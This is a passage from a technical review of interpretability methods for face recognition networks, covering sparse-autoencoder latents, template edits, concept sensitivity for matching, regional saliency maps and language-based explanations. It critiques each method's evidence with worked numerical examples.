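| Young male Asians | 95.5% | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | 88.8% | 41 | 92 |
| Overweight | 59.6% | 87 | 31 |
| Squinting | 24.7% | 170 | 8 |
| Large forehead | 16.9% | 233 | 5 |

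The researchers decided which answers matched, and they were fairly generous. For "large forehead", they accepted "elliptical head shape". Even so, five out of six people saw something else in those pictures or nothing at all, so "large forehead" is little more than the researchers' guess.

High agreement among people describing a latent's pictures doesn't establish what the latent responds to. People who see 256 pictures of old men with beards will mention old men with beards, whether the latent responds to the beard, the age, the sex or all three. The pictures are also only the ones that activate the latent most, so a latent could have 256 clear pictures of baseball caps at the top of its list and thousands of unrelated pictures further down.

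### Removing the beard, the cap and the bindi

A more direct test is to change the attribute and see whether the latent responds. Rot and colleagues edited 62 pictures for the bindi latent and 16 for each of four other latents. The last column gives the similarity between the templates of the original and edited pictures.

| Latent | Edit | Activation before | Activation after | Template similarity |
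|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | Remove the beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Baseball caps | Remove the cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Bald white men | Add hair | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Eyeglasses | Remove the glasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | Remove the bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

All five latents became much weaker, and two switched off. The latent for "older men, beards" evidently depends on the beard, since removing it still leaves an old man. This is the best evidence in the study that the names describe something the network responds to.

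The evidence would be stronger with a control edit, because these latents are active for very few pictures and might switch off after any large change to the template. The edits did cause large changes. Removing a bindi, which covers a tiny part of the face, altered the template more than removing a cap did. Either the network is very sensitive to bindis, or the editing software also changed other parts of the face. Erasing a mole of the same size with the same software would help show which explanation is right.

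Rot and colleagues argue that their edits affected only the intended latent, because the number of active latents usually fell by about one, for example from 942 to 940 or 941. But the number can stay the same even when different latents become active. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active before an edit and latents 3, 4 and 5 are active afterwards, the count is three both times. A TopK SAE fixes the count by design.

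The similarities also make this explanation unlikely. Active latents in the JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace had an average strength of about 1.9, so a latent with a strength of 1.67 was an ordinary one among more than 900. Switching it off alone could hardly lower the similarity to 0.73. Many other latents must have changed in strength too, even if the number of active latents stayed the same.

### One person in 92 pictures

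Of the bindi latent's top 256 pictures, 92 (36%) show the same person. For "dark hair", which was not in the survey results, one person accounts for 106 pictures. The bindi latent could also respond to one woman's face and to people who resemble her, although a viewer who sees a page of women with bindis would name it after the bindi.

Rot and colleagues considered this possibility. On average, the top pictures for a latent showed 144 different people, compared with 196 for the pictures that activated it least. They conclude that the latents are only marginally more focused on identity than a random sample. But the number varies widely between latents, with 246 people for "bald white men" and 41 for "bindi". The comparison group is also odd, since 256 pictures drawn at random from 17 million pictures of 360,000 people should show close to 256 different people rather than 196.

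The edits suggest that the latent doesn't respond to identity alone, because removing the bindi cut its activation by more than three-quarters without changing who the person was. The remaining activation of 0.39 might come from identity, other aspects of appearance or imperfect editing. Adding bindis to people who don't wear them would be a more informative test. If that activated the latent for many different people, it would be reasonable to call it a bindi latent.

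As with concept sets, the simplest safeguard is to use one picture per person. This would not affect "bald white men" much, but it would replace most of the pictures for "bindi" and "young male Asians", and some of the concepts' names might change.

### Finding a feature from a description

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) adopt this safeguard in *SCOUT*, where a user first describes a concept in words and the method then looks for a latent that fits. Earlier, Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) matched templates with a fixed list of attribute descriptions in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*.

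In the first of SCOUT's four stages, Todorov and colleagues trained an SAE on the Glint360K templates of each of four recognition networks, including versions of AdaFace and ArcFace. These SAEs are much smaller than the earlier ones, with 8,192 latents each, of which 32 are active on average.

In the second stage, CLIP scores every picture against three descriptions of the concept and three of its absence. For baldness, these include "visible scalp" and "thick hair". The 1,024 pictures with the highest scores become the examples and the 1,024 with the lowest become the counterexamples. SCOUT then computes each latent's selectivity:

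selectivity = share of examples that activate it − share of counterexamples that activate it

A latent that is active for 75% of the bald faces and 5% of the others has a selectivity of 0.70. The ten most selective latents go on to a second test, which uses the 10,000 pictures that activate the latent most, with no person appearing twice:

agreement = share of these pictures that CLIP scores above 0.5 for the concept

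SCOUT keeps a latent only if its agreement is at least 80%. In the four networks, the latents for "bald" had selectivities between 0.57 and 0.79 and agreements between 92% and 100%. Other searches found latents for "long red hair", "singing" and "forehead dot". The "forehead dot" latent had an agreement of 82.5%, which makes it more plausible that AdaFace templates encode bindis and not just one woman who wears them.

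A latent can pass these tests and still cover only part of a concept. The latent for "smiling" in the ArcFace network had an agreement of 83.9% but a selectivity of only 0.249, which means that the share of smiling faces it misses and the share of unsmiling faces it responds to add up to about 75 percentage points. It is a poor detector of smiles, even though moving along its direction may add one to a face.

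The third stage decodes templates into pictures, and the fourth changes the templates. If *x* is a template of length 1 and *d* is the latent's dictionary vector, also scaled to length 1, the edited template is

*x*′ = (*x* + α*d*) / ‖*x* + α*d*‖

SCOUT decodes *x* and *x*′ into pictures and scores both with CLIP. The gain is the difference between the scores. For this step, Todorov and colleagues wrote five new descriptions of the concept and five of its absence, then averaged the results over all 100 ways of choosing three of each. This prevents a latent from scoring well only because it suits a particular wording. With α = 0.4, the average gain for "bald" over 100 LFW faces was between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the network.

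SCOUT's edits are interventions, but unlike FaceMINT's, they change the template after the network has produced it. Removing a cap from a photograph, as in FaceMINT, tests how the network responds to caps. Editing the template tests how the decoder and the matching system respond, so it can't show that the network uses baldness when it produces a template.

### How demanding is the identity test?

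Todorov and colleagues report that their edits have a negligible effect on identity matching. Their main measure of how far an edit moves the template is its similarity to the original, which was about 0.98 at α = 0.2 and 0.93 at α = 0.4. These values follow almost entirely from the size of the step. For any direction at right angles to the template,

similarity = 1 / √(1 + α²)

which gives 0.98 and 0.93 whether the direction represents baldness or nothing at all.

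The test with actual face pairs is more informative. The researchers set each network's threshold to give a false match rate of 1% on LFW, then edited one template in each pair with α = 1, trying every direction in the dictionary. Without edits, the false non-match rate was between 0.20% and 0.33%. No direction raised it by more than 0.50 percentage points. If they used LFW's standard 3,000 same-person pairs, that is at most 15 more pairs wrongly rejected.

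An edit with α = 1 adds a vector as long as the template itself, but if the direction is unrelated to the other template in the pair, the edit only multiplies the pair's similarity by 0.71. With a threshold of 0.20, it can cause a rejection only if the original similarity was between 0.20 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.40, the range is 0.40 to 0.57, which probably includes many more pairs.

A false match rate of 1% allows a low threshold, and LFW is an easy test by current standards. NIST's tests use far stricter thresholds, at which the same edits could cause many more rejections.

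The test also measures only false non-matches. Suppose two strangers' templates have a similarity of 0, and both are at right angles to the "bald" direction. Adding that direction to both templates with α = 1 raises their similarity to 0.5, above many thresholds. Anyone who uses such edits to create training data, as Todorov and colleagues plan to, would need to measure false matches too.

### Comparison with editing the picture

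SCOUT's competitors edit a picture and then compute a new template from it. Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two of these methods, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, on 100 high-quality celebrity pictures per attribute. The table shows the largest gain each method reached for a sufficient share of the pictures, and the template similarity at that gain.

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
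|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT's identity similarity is much higher than those of StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, but it measures something different. For StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, the edited picture goes back through the recognition network, so the image generator's errors lower the similarity. SCOUT compares the edited template with the original, and its decoded picture never goes back through the network. For "bald", the gain of 0.92 therefore describes the decoded picture, but the similarity of 0.91 describes the edited template, which the picture may not match.

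Todorov and colleagues call the comparison conservative because the competing methods start from a picture that a generator has already rebuilt, rather than the original photograph. This removes some of their disadvantage, but they still have to pass the edited picture through the network. A fairer test would do the same with SCOUT's pictures. The reconstructions by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had similarities of around 0.7 without any edit, so much of SCOUT's lead could disappear.

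### What the dictionary leaves out

SCOUT's small dictionary rebuilds templates only roughly. The cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt templates is 0.77 to 0.83, depending on the network. Even with the best scaling, a cosine of *c* leaves 1 − *c*² of the original template's squared length unexplained, which is 31% to 41% here.

The paper describes the reconstruction error, 0.0006 to 0.0008, as low. These figures fit the cosines only if they are averages over the template's 512 numbers. The total squared error is then as high as 512 × 0.0008, or about 0.41, for a template whose squared length is 1.

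Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE is not meant for accurate reconstruction. They use it as a list of directions and add those directions to the original template, so an edit keeps the part of the template that the SAE doesn't explain. The latents can't fully describe a template, because at least 31% of it lies outside the dictionary, and that part may well include details that distinguish one person from another.

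The rough reconstruction also indicates how large the edits are. If 32 latents contribute equally and their vectors are nearly at right angles, each contributes about 0.14 to the template. An edit with α = 0.4 is about three times as large as this, and one with α = 1 is about seven times as large. The edited templates may be unlike any that the network produces from a photograph.

### CLIP's judgements and the decoder's habits

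CLIP selects the example pictures, rates the latent's top pictures and scores the decoded faces. Using new descriptions for the last step protects against results that depend on particular wording, but not against CLIP's own associations. If CLIP tends to give older men a higher score for "bald", SCOUT may select a latent that partly represents older men. Moving along that latent would make the decoded face older, and CLIP would then give it a higher score for "bald" however the description was worded.

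The decoder could contribute to the same error. It may draw less hair when a template moves towards older men, because the older men in its training pictures had less. Todorov and colleagues address this by decoding the same edits with the Deep Face Decoder and with Arc2Face, an independently trained diffusion model. For smiling, overweight, grey beards and sunglasses, the average gains went in the same direction with both decoders. The sizes could differ considerably. For one face, the gain for "smiling" was 0.32 with one decoder and 0.94 with the other.

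This makes it unlikely that the effects are specific to one decoder. But both decoders learned from photographs of people, in which grey beards tend to appear with wrinkles and baldness with age, so both could have learned the same correlations. SCOUT also reports the gain only for the concept used in the search. Measuring age, gender and the other attributes in the same pictures would show how much else changed.

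It is also unclear how much the SAE itself adds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions in which they held the directions or the activation patterns at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. SCOUT reports no such control. The best of 8,192 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given concept direction, so a random dictionary would probably do worse on face templates, but testing this would take little compute.

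Taking the difference of averages is a more serious alternative to using an SAE. After using CLIP to select 1,024 examples and 1,024 counterexamples, a researcher can subtract one group's average template from the other's to get a direction without an SAE, much as Plesh and colleagues did with labelled photographs. SCOUT starts from a concept that the user can already name, and Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be at a disadvantage in that situation.

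Real photographs could settle some of these doubts without CLIP's scores or a decoder. A researcher could photograph 100 people with and without glasses, subtract each person's template without glasses from the one with glasses, and compare the average difference with the dictionary vector for "eyeglasses". If the two pointed in nearly the same direction, the vector would represent how glasses change a template. The edited pictures in FaceMINT would allow a similar comparison for beards, caps and bindis.

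## Can concepts explain why two faces match?

TCAV can't be applied directly to face matching, because it needs a class logit and a deployed face recognition network doesn't have one. An explanation of a match also has to cover both pictures. Saying that a man has a beard is not enough, because the beard can move his template closer to one man's and further from another's.

### Networks with one output per person

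TCAV works as usual if a network only has to recognise a fixed group, such as a company's 200 employees, because the network can then have one logit for each person. A score of 0.9 for "beard" on employee 17 would mean that a small step towards "beard" raises his logit for 90% of his photographs. The score would depend on his colleagues, because the network can learn to rely on his beard if he is the only man with one, but would need other features if the company were full of bearded men.

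Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, studied a network of this type with 2,000 outputs, without using TCAV. They rendered every face from a 3D model so that they could change its shape and its texture (the colours on its surface) separately. Each identity appeared in about 13,000 images, which covered three ages, seven expressions, and many angles and kinds of lighting. The network identified more than 99.9% of the test images correctly.

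The researchers then took two of the identities and made 10,000 random variations of their shape and texture. The network still recognised every face with an altered shape, but altering the texture cut its accuracy by about 55%. To people, the faces with altered shapes look like slightly different people, while those with altered textures look like the same person. Distorting the shape five times as much made the faces grotesque, but the network still gave them the original identities 97% and 94% of the time.

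Xu and colleagues also measured which points on the face affected each identity's output. One identity's output depended on the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead and the texture around the mouth. The other's depended on the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. An explanation that suits one person may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same network.

Other networks may not give texture this much weight. Expressions change a face's shape, so training on seven expressions per person may have led this network to give shape less weight. Leroy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues in which recognition networks relied more on jawlines and facial proportions than on expression and head angle. That analysis compared shape with temporary properties, not with texture, so the two results are compatible.

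### A concept sensitivity for cosine similarity

When there is no logit, we can put the similarity to a second template in its place. The following formula is an illustration of how this could work. Let *f* be the template of the photograph we want to explain, *g* the template of the reference photograph, scaled to length 1, and *v* a concept direction of length 1. The similarity is *g* · *f* / |*f*|. A small step along *v* changes *g* · *f* at the rate *g* · *v* and changes the length |*f*| at the rate *f̂* · *v*, where *f̂* is *f* scaled to length 1. The rule for differentiating a fraction then gives

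sensitivity = (*g* · *v* − cos(*f*, *g*) *f̂* · *v*) / |*f*|

The first term is how far the reference template extends along the concept direction. The second term removes the part of the step that only makes *f* longer, since length doesn't affect cosine similarity.

Suppose *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.8. For the direction (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A step of 0.1 changes *f* to (1, 0.1) and raises the similarity to 0.856, close to the formula's estimate of 0.86. For the direction (1, 0), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, because the step lengthens *f* without changing its direction.

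No direction can have a sensitivity above √(1 − cos²)/|*f*|, which is 0.6 in this example. If the templates had 512 numbers instead of two, a random direction would typically have a sensitivity of about 0.6/√512, or 0.03, positive or negative. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.03 would then be no more relevant to the pair than a random direction.

A positive sensitivity means that adding a little of the concept to the first photograph would make it more similar to this reference photograph. For "eyeglasses", the likely reason is that the person in the reference photograph wears them, but glasses may not explain the match. Suppose both people wear glasses, the similarity is 0.43, the threshold is 0.40 and the sensitivity is 0.2. The first photograph's template would have to move about 0.15 away from "eyeglasses" to undo the match. If actually taking off the glasses moves it by only 0.05, the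 similarity falls by 0.01 and the photographs still match.

When the CAV is computed at the template, the formula contains three vectors, so it describes only how the system compares templates. To study how the network produces them, a researcher can compute a CAV at an earlier layer and differentiate the similarity through the remaining layers, as TCAV does with a logit.

### Why averages over pairs can mislead

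TCAV summarises a class by counting positive sensitivities, which can hide a strong effect when the inputs are pairs of faces. Suppose the sensitivity to "eyeglasses" is 0.2 for 50 pairs in which the reference person wears glasses and −0.2 for 50 pairs in which the reference person does not. The average is 0 and half the values are positive, so TCAV would indicate no influence, even though glasses affect the similarity in all 100 pairs.

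Reporting the two groups separately solves this. Another option is to average the absolute sensitivities and compare the result with the same average for random directions. It also makes sense to separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, because a rise in similarity helps the system when both faces belong to the same person but can cause a false match when they don't.

For a single pair, we can also divide the similarity itself among concepts. If both templates have length 1 and the concept directions are at right angles to each other, then

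similarity = Σᵢ (*f* · *v*ᵢ)(*g* · *v*ᵢ) + remainder

Suppose two templates have a similarity of 0.62. Their values along "beard" are 0.4 and 0.3, which contributes 0.12. Their values along "eyeglasses" are −0.2 and 0.3, which contributes −0.06. Together, the two concepts account for 0.06 of the similarity, and the remaining 0.56 comes from unnamed directions. This calculation is exact, but its interpretation depends on how well each direction isolates its concept. If the "beard" direction also carries age, part of the 0.12 is due to the two men's ages. The directions for correlated concepts are not naturally at right angles, so the researcher would also have to adjust them first, and the contributions would depend on the adjustment.

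### Covering the same region in both faces

Published explanations of face matching have mostly worked with the pictures instead. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, divide each face into 13 regions, such as the right eye and the left side of the mouth, with one region for everything outside the face. They cover the same region in both photographs and compute

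difference = original similarity − similarity with the region covered

If covering the eyes in both faces lowers the similarity from 0.60 to 0.52, the difference is 0.08, and the method colours the eyes orange for "similar". If the similarity rises to 0.63, the difference is −0.03, and the method colours them purple for "dissimilar". Because it covers both faces, the method suits this task better than an ordinary saliency map, which treats one picture at a time.

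The researchers first ranked the regions by their importance for 200 CelebA pictures, using two versions of FaceNet. The background ranked first in both versions. It may include hair and ears, which the researchers had left out of their list of facial regions because they assumed these had little influence. The background may also have ranked first because it is large.

To test the maps, the researchers pasted part of one face onto the other. The pasted region usually changed from dissimilar to similar and the similarity between the faces rose, as it should. But untouched regions sometimes changed colour too, such as an eye in one example and a cheek in another. The researchers suggest that the patches overlapped several regions and that the network processes the face as a whole. If the network does process the face as a whole, no list of separate regions can fully account for a match.

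*Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to as many as 30 regions. It also tested the importance rankings by covering regions from most to least important in 350 pairs of photographs. All three ranking methods changed the similarity more than a random order did at some point, and LIME, a widely used explanation method, did best.

The numbers shown to users are harder to interpret, because the method adjusts the differences in three ways. It divides each difference by the region's share of the picture once for each photograph, so a region that covers 2% of both pictures counts 25 times as much as one that covers 10%, although it is only five times smaller. The 2025 version also multiplies by the region's overall rank, so with 30 regions the top one counts 30 times as much as the last. Finally, the method scales positive and negative values separately.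 If the only negative value is −0.001, it becomes −100%, and a region that barely affects the similarity looks like the most dissimilar part of the face. One participant in the researchers' survey wrote, "I cannot understand how you got the 64% value".

Of the 61 people in that survey, 78% preferred the new maps to an ordinary LIME heat map and 12% preferred LIME. Many said the facial regions were closer to how they compare faces themselves. Doh and colleagues recruited some participants through one author's Instagram account and their own universities' mailing lists, and acknowledge that the sample may be too similar to themselves. The survey measured people's preferences and did not test whether they could predict which photographs would match. One participant who preferred LIME objected to translating the method into "human-friendly terms" if this made it less accurate.

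Like other saliency maps, even an accurate map of this type does not show whether the network responded to the width of the noses, their length or the shadows beside them.

### Explanations in words

Language can name such properties, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with the network. Doh and colleagues gave three small language models the similarity score and the table of regional contributions and asked for a simple explanation. The models had no other information about the decision, so their explanations could be less accurate than the table but not more. One of them, CodeLlama, wrote that a grandmother's nose might look dissimilar after a year while her eyes still looked similar, which nothing in the table supports.

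*From Pixels to Words* (DeAndres-Tame, Faisal and colleagues, 2024) also combines general-purpose explanation methods with language, in an interactive system. Manojlovska and colleagues instead start from the template and align it with descriptions of facial attributes. If the templates of two faces both yield "beard" and "high forehead", a user learns what the templates encode, but not whether those properties produced the match. Testing this would require changing the properties, and Todorov and colleagues list Manojlovska and colleagues' method among those that do not validate their results by intervention.

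*VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to compare two faces and explain the result in a paragraph. The training data contains 79,771 pairs from VGGFace2, of which 7,689 show the same person. A vision-language model described each face. A language model then received the two descriptions and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of why the faces did or did not match. Human annotators checked the explanations.

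The writer knew whether the faces matched, so it could interpret the same evidence either way. One published example attributes slightly different eye colours in a matching pair to lighting or grooming, while another treats a difference in eye colour as evidence that the faces belong to different people. A model trained on such text learns to justify a verdict regardless of how that verdict was reached.

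Some differences exist only in the descriptions, not in the faces. For one matching pair of pictures of a woman, the minor difference given in the explanation is "the level of detail regarding facial hair", which seems to mean that one description covered facial hair at greater length than the other.

The evaluation can't detect these problems because Hannan and colleagues score the model by how closely its text resembles the training explanations. On METEOR, a measure of overlap between texts, it scored 0.399 on the shorter explanations, compared with 0.323 for an earlier design. A model could score well by imitating the training explanations, including their mistakes. A more useful test would edit the property cited in the text. If the text says that two faces differ because of their eyebrows, giving them the same eyebrows should raise their similarity, and editing a property the text doesn't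 mention should change it less.

The explanations also apply only to this model. Hannan and colleagues adjust the face network along with the language model in the last stage of training, so the explanations don't account for the original network's decisions. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, by Sony, Jain and Ross, examines how reliable language explanations are for photographs with extreme head angles.

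### Is identity a list of traits?

All these methods assume that people could describe the reasons for a match if they had the right words. On one view, this is correct because a person's identity is a combination of describable traits. Millions of people have a wide nose, but far fewer also have thin lips, a cleft chin and close-set eyes. On the opposing view, faces differ mostly in fine details or in patterns spread over the whole face, and no language has names for these.

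The first view has some early experimental support. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained classifiers to recognise describable attributes such as gender, race and age, then compared the classifiers' outputs to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) credit this approach with improving recognition before deep learning.

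The same work also includes a method that fits the second view better, the simile classifier, which measures how closely a face, or part of one, resembles that of a reference person. Having "a mouth like Anna's" is a real property that people may recognise but might struggle to describe. Kumar and colleagues introduced these classifiers because the method needs no hand-labelled attributes.

In principle, a list of traits could contain enough information to tell people apart, but the traits are hard to read reliably from photographs. Forty independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half the population, allow about a trillion combinations. If each answer is wrong for 10% of photographs, the probability that two pictures of the same person get the same answer is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they match on about 33 of the 40 traits on average. Pictures of strangers match on about 20. A system that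 requires at least 33 matches would wrongly accept about 1 in 47,000 pairs of strangers, but it would also reject about 43% of same-person pairs. Results would be worse with real traits, because many are correlated or rare.

Using the classifiers' scores instead of yes-or-no answers preserves more information, such as how wide a nose is, but makes the result harder to interpret. The difference between "wide nose" scores of 0.71 and 0.73 may reflect the lighting or some detail of the nose other than its width. If the system uses such differences to identify people, it is no longer relying only on the named trait. Matching from attribute scores is therefore weaker support for the first view than it seems. Replacing the scores with a few coarse levels, such as "narrow", "medium" and "wide", would show how much of the accuracy depends on the named trait.

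Newer designs that build descriptions into the network also have this problem. *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability* (2024) adds a concept bottleneck, a layer that scores how well an image fits each expert description in a set, and applies it to face recognition and chest X-rays. The paper calls the resulting explanations faithful because the decision depends on these scores, but that dependence doesn't guarantee that each score measures only the feature described.

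Accuracy figures can't settle the dispute either. *Tom-vs-Pete Classifiers and Identity-Preserving Alignment* (Berg and Belhumeur, 2012) reports 93.10% accuracy on LFW, using classifiers that each learn to tell two particular people apart. Its alignment method tries to preserve easily described differences, such as thicker lips or a wider nose. Hannan and colleagues report 99.65% for the deep network they start from, which makes its error rate about 20 times lower. The extra accuracy could come from unnamed differences, or equally from measuring lips and noses better with far more training data.

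Yin and colleagues train a network to produce a template in which each number responds to one part of the face. They penalise filters that respond to the same places. They also show the network a second copy of each face with an area covered, and train it to keep most of the template unchanged. Covering the nose should then affect only the few numbers that depend on it. They report recognition accuracy similar to or better than that of ordinary versions of the same networks.

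This result weakens the idea that accurate recognition requires mixing information from the whole face. It doesn't show that the network's numbers match concepts we can name, because a number that responds only to the nose can still measure something about noses that we have no word for.

### Matching with named directions only

A more direct test would apply Kumar and colleagues' idea to a modern template. A researcher could find directions for 40 named attributes, keep only each template's values along those directions, and measure how well the system still matches faces. This is the completeness test from concept discovery, except that it measures matching accuracy instead of classification accuracy.

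Parde and colleagues found that even 16 randomly chosen units of a template retain much of the information about identity. Good results from 40 named directions would therefore mean little unless 40 random directions did clearly worse.

The opposite test removes the named directions and keeps the rest. If identity is spread redundantly over 512 numbers, the same network might recognise most people from 40 named directions alone and also from the other 472 dimensions alone. Traits would then be sufficient for recognising most people, but not necessary.

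### Removing attributes from templates

Privacy research has produced methods for the second test, because system owners may want templates that identify people without revealing their gender or age. Todorov and colleagues describe three. PFRNet learns to separate selected attributes from identity and removes them from the template. Multi-IVE and ASPECD extend this to several attributes at once or to attributes with more than two categories.

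After TEMPER, the method by Öztürk and colleagues, made gender hard to predict, most same-person pairs still matched, so the system can match them without easily readable gender information. This is limited evidence about identity, because two photographs of one person nearly always agree on gender, and removing a stable attribute like this should mainly affect pairs of strangers.

Suppose the templates of men have a value of 0.2 along a gender direction and those of women have −0.2. The direction then adds 0.04 to the similarity of two people of the same gender and subtracts 0.04 for a man and a woman. If a genuine pair has a similarity of 0.70 and a man and a woman have a similarity of 0.37, removing the direction and scaling the templates back to length 1 changes these similarities to about 0.69 and 0.43. At a threshold of 0.40, the genuine pair still matches, but the man and woman now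 match too. The results of a removal experiment therefore need to include false matches, especially between people who differ in the attribute.

Removing gender also leaves most describable traits in place, including many related ones, such as the shape of the jaw and eyebrows. To support the second view, a researcher would have to remove many traits together and find that accuracy fell no more than after removing the same number of random directions. The researcher would also have to show that the traits were gone, not just hidden from a simple classifier.

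SCOUT's identity test covers a different case because it adds one feature at a time instead of removing the traits that two photographs share.

### Twins and lookalikes

The five algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues highlighted almost always matched identical twins to each other. Twins share nearly all the traits that people would use to describe a face, so this result fits the view that networks rely on describable traits. It fits almost as well with the view that networks rely on fine facial structure, because twins share much of that too. The result does count against the idea that these algorithms depended heavily on tiny individual marks such as moles, which families often use to tell twins apart.

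It would be more informative to select pairs of strangers whose corrected labels match on all 40 CelebA attributes and compare their similarities with those of random strangers. In one network that Leroy and colleagues measured, the average similarity was close to 0 for strangers and about 0.71 for pictures of the same person. If strangers with matching labels averaged 0.10, agreement on those attributes would close only about a seventh of that gap, whereas an average of 0.50 would close most of it.

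Leroy and colleagues found that no single attribute separates templates as identity does, but the small effects of all 40 could still add up. Even a low value for all 40 together would not rule out a better list, because CelebA has no labels for the distance between the eyes or the length of the chin. A researcher could add such measurements one by one and see whether the value keeps rising toward 0.71 or levels off well below it.
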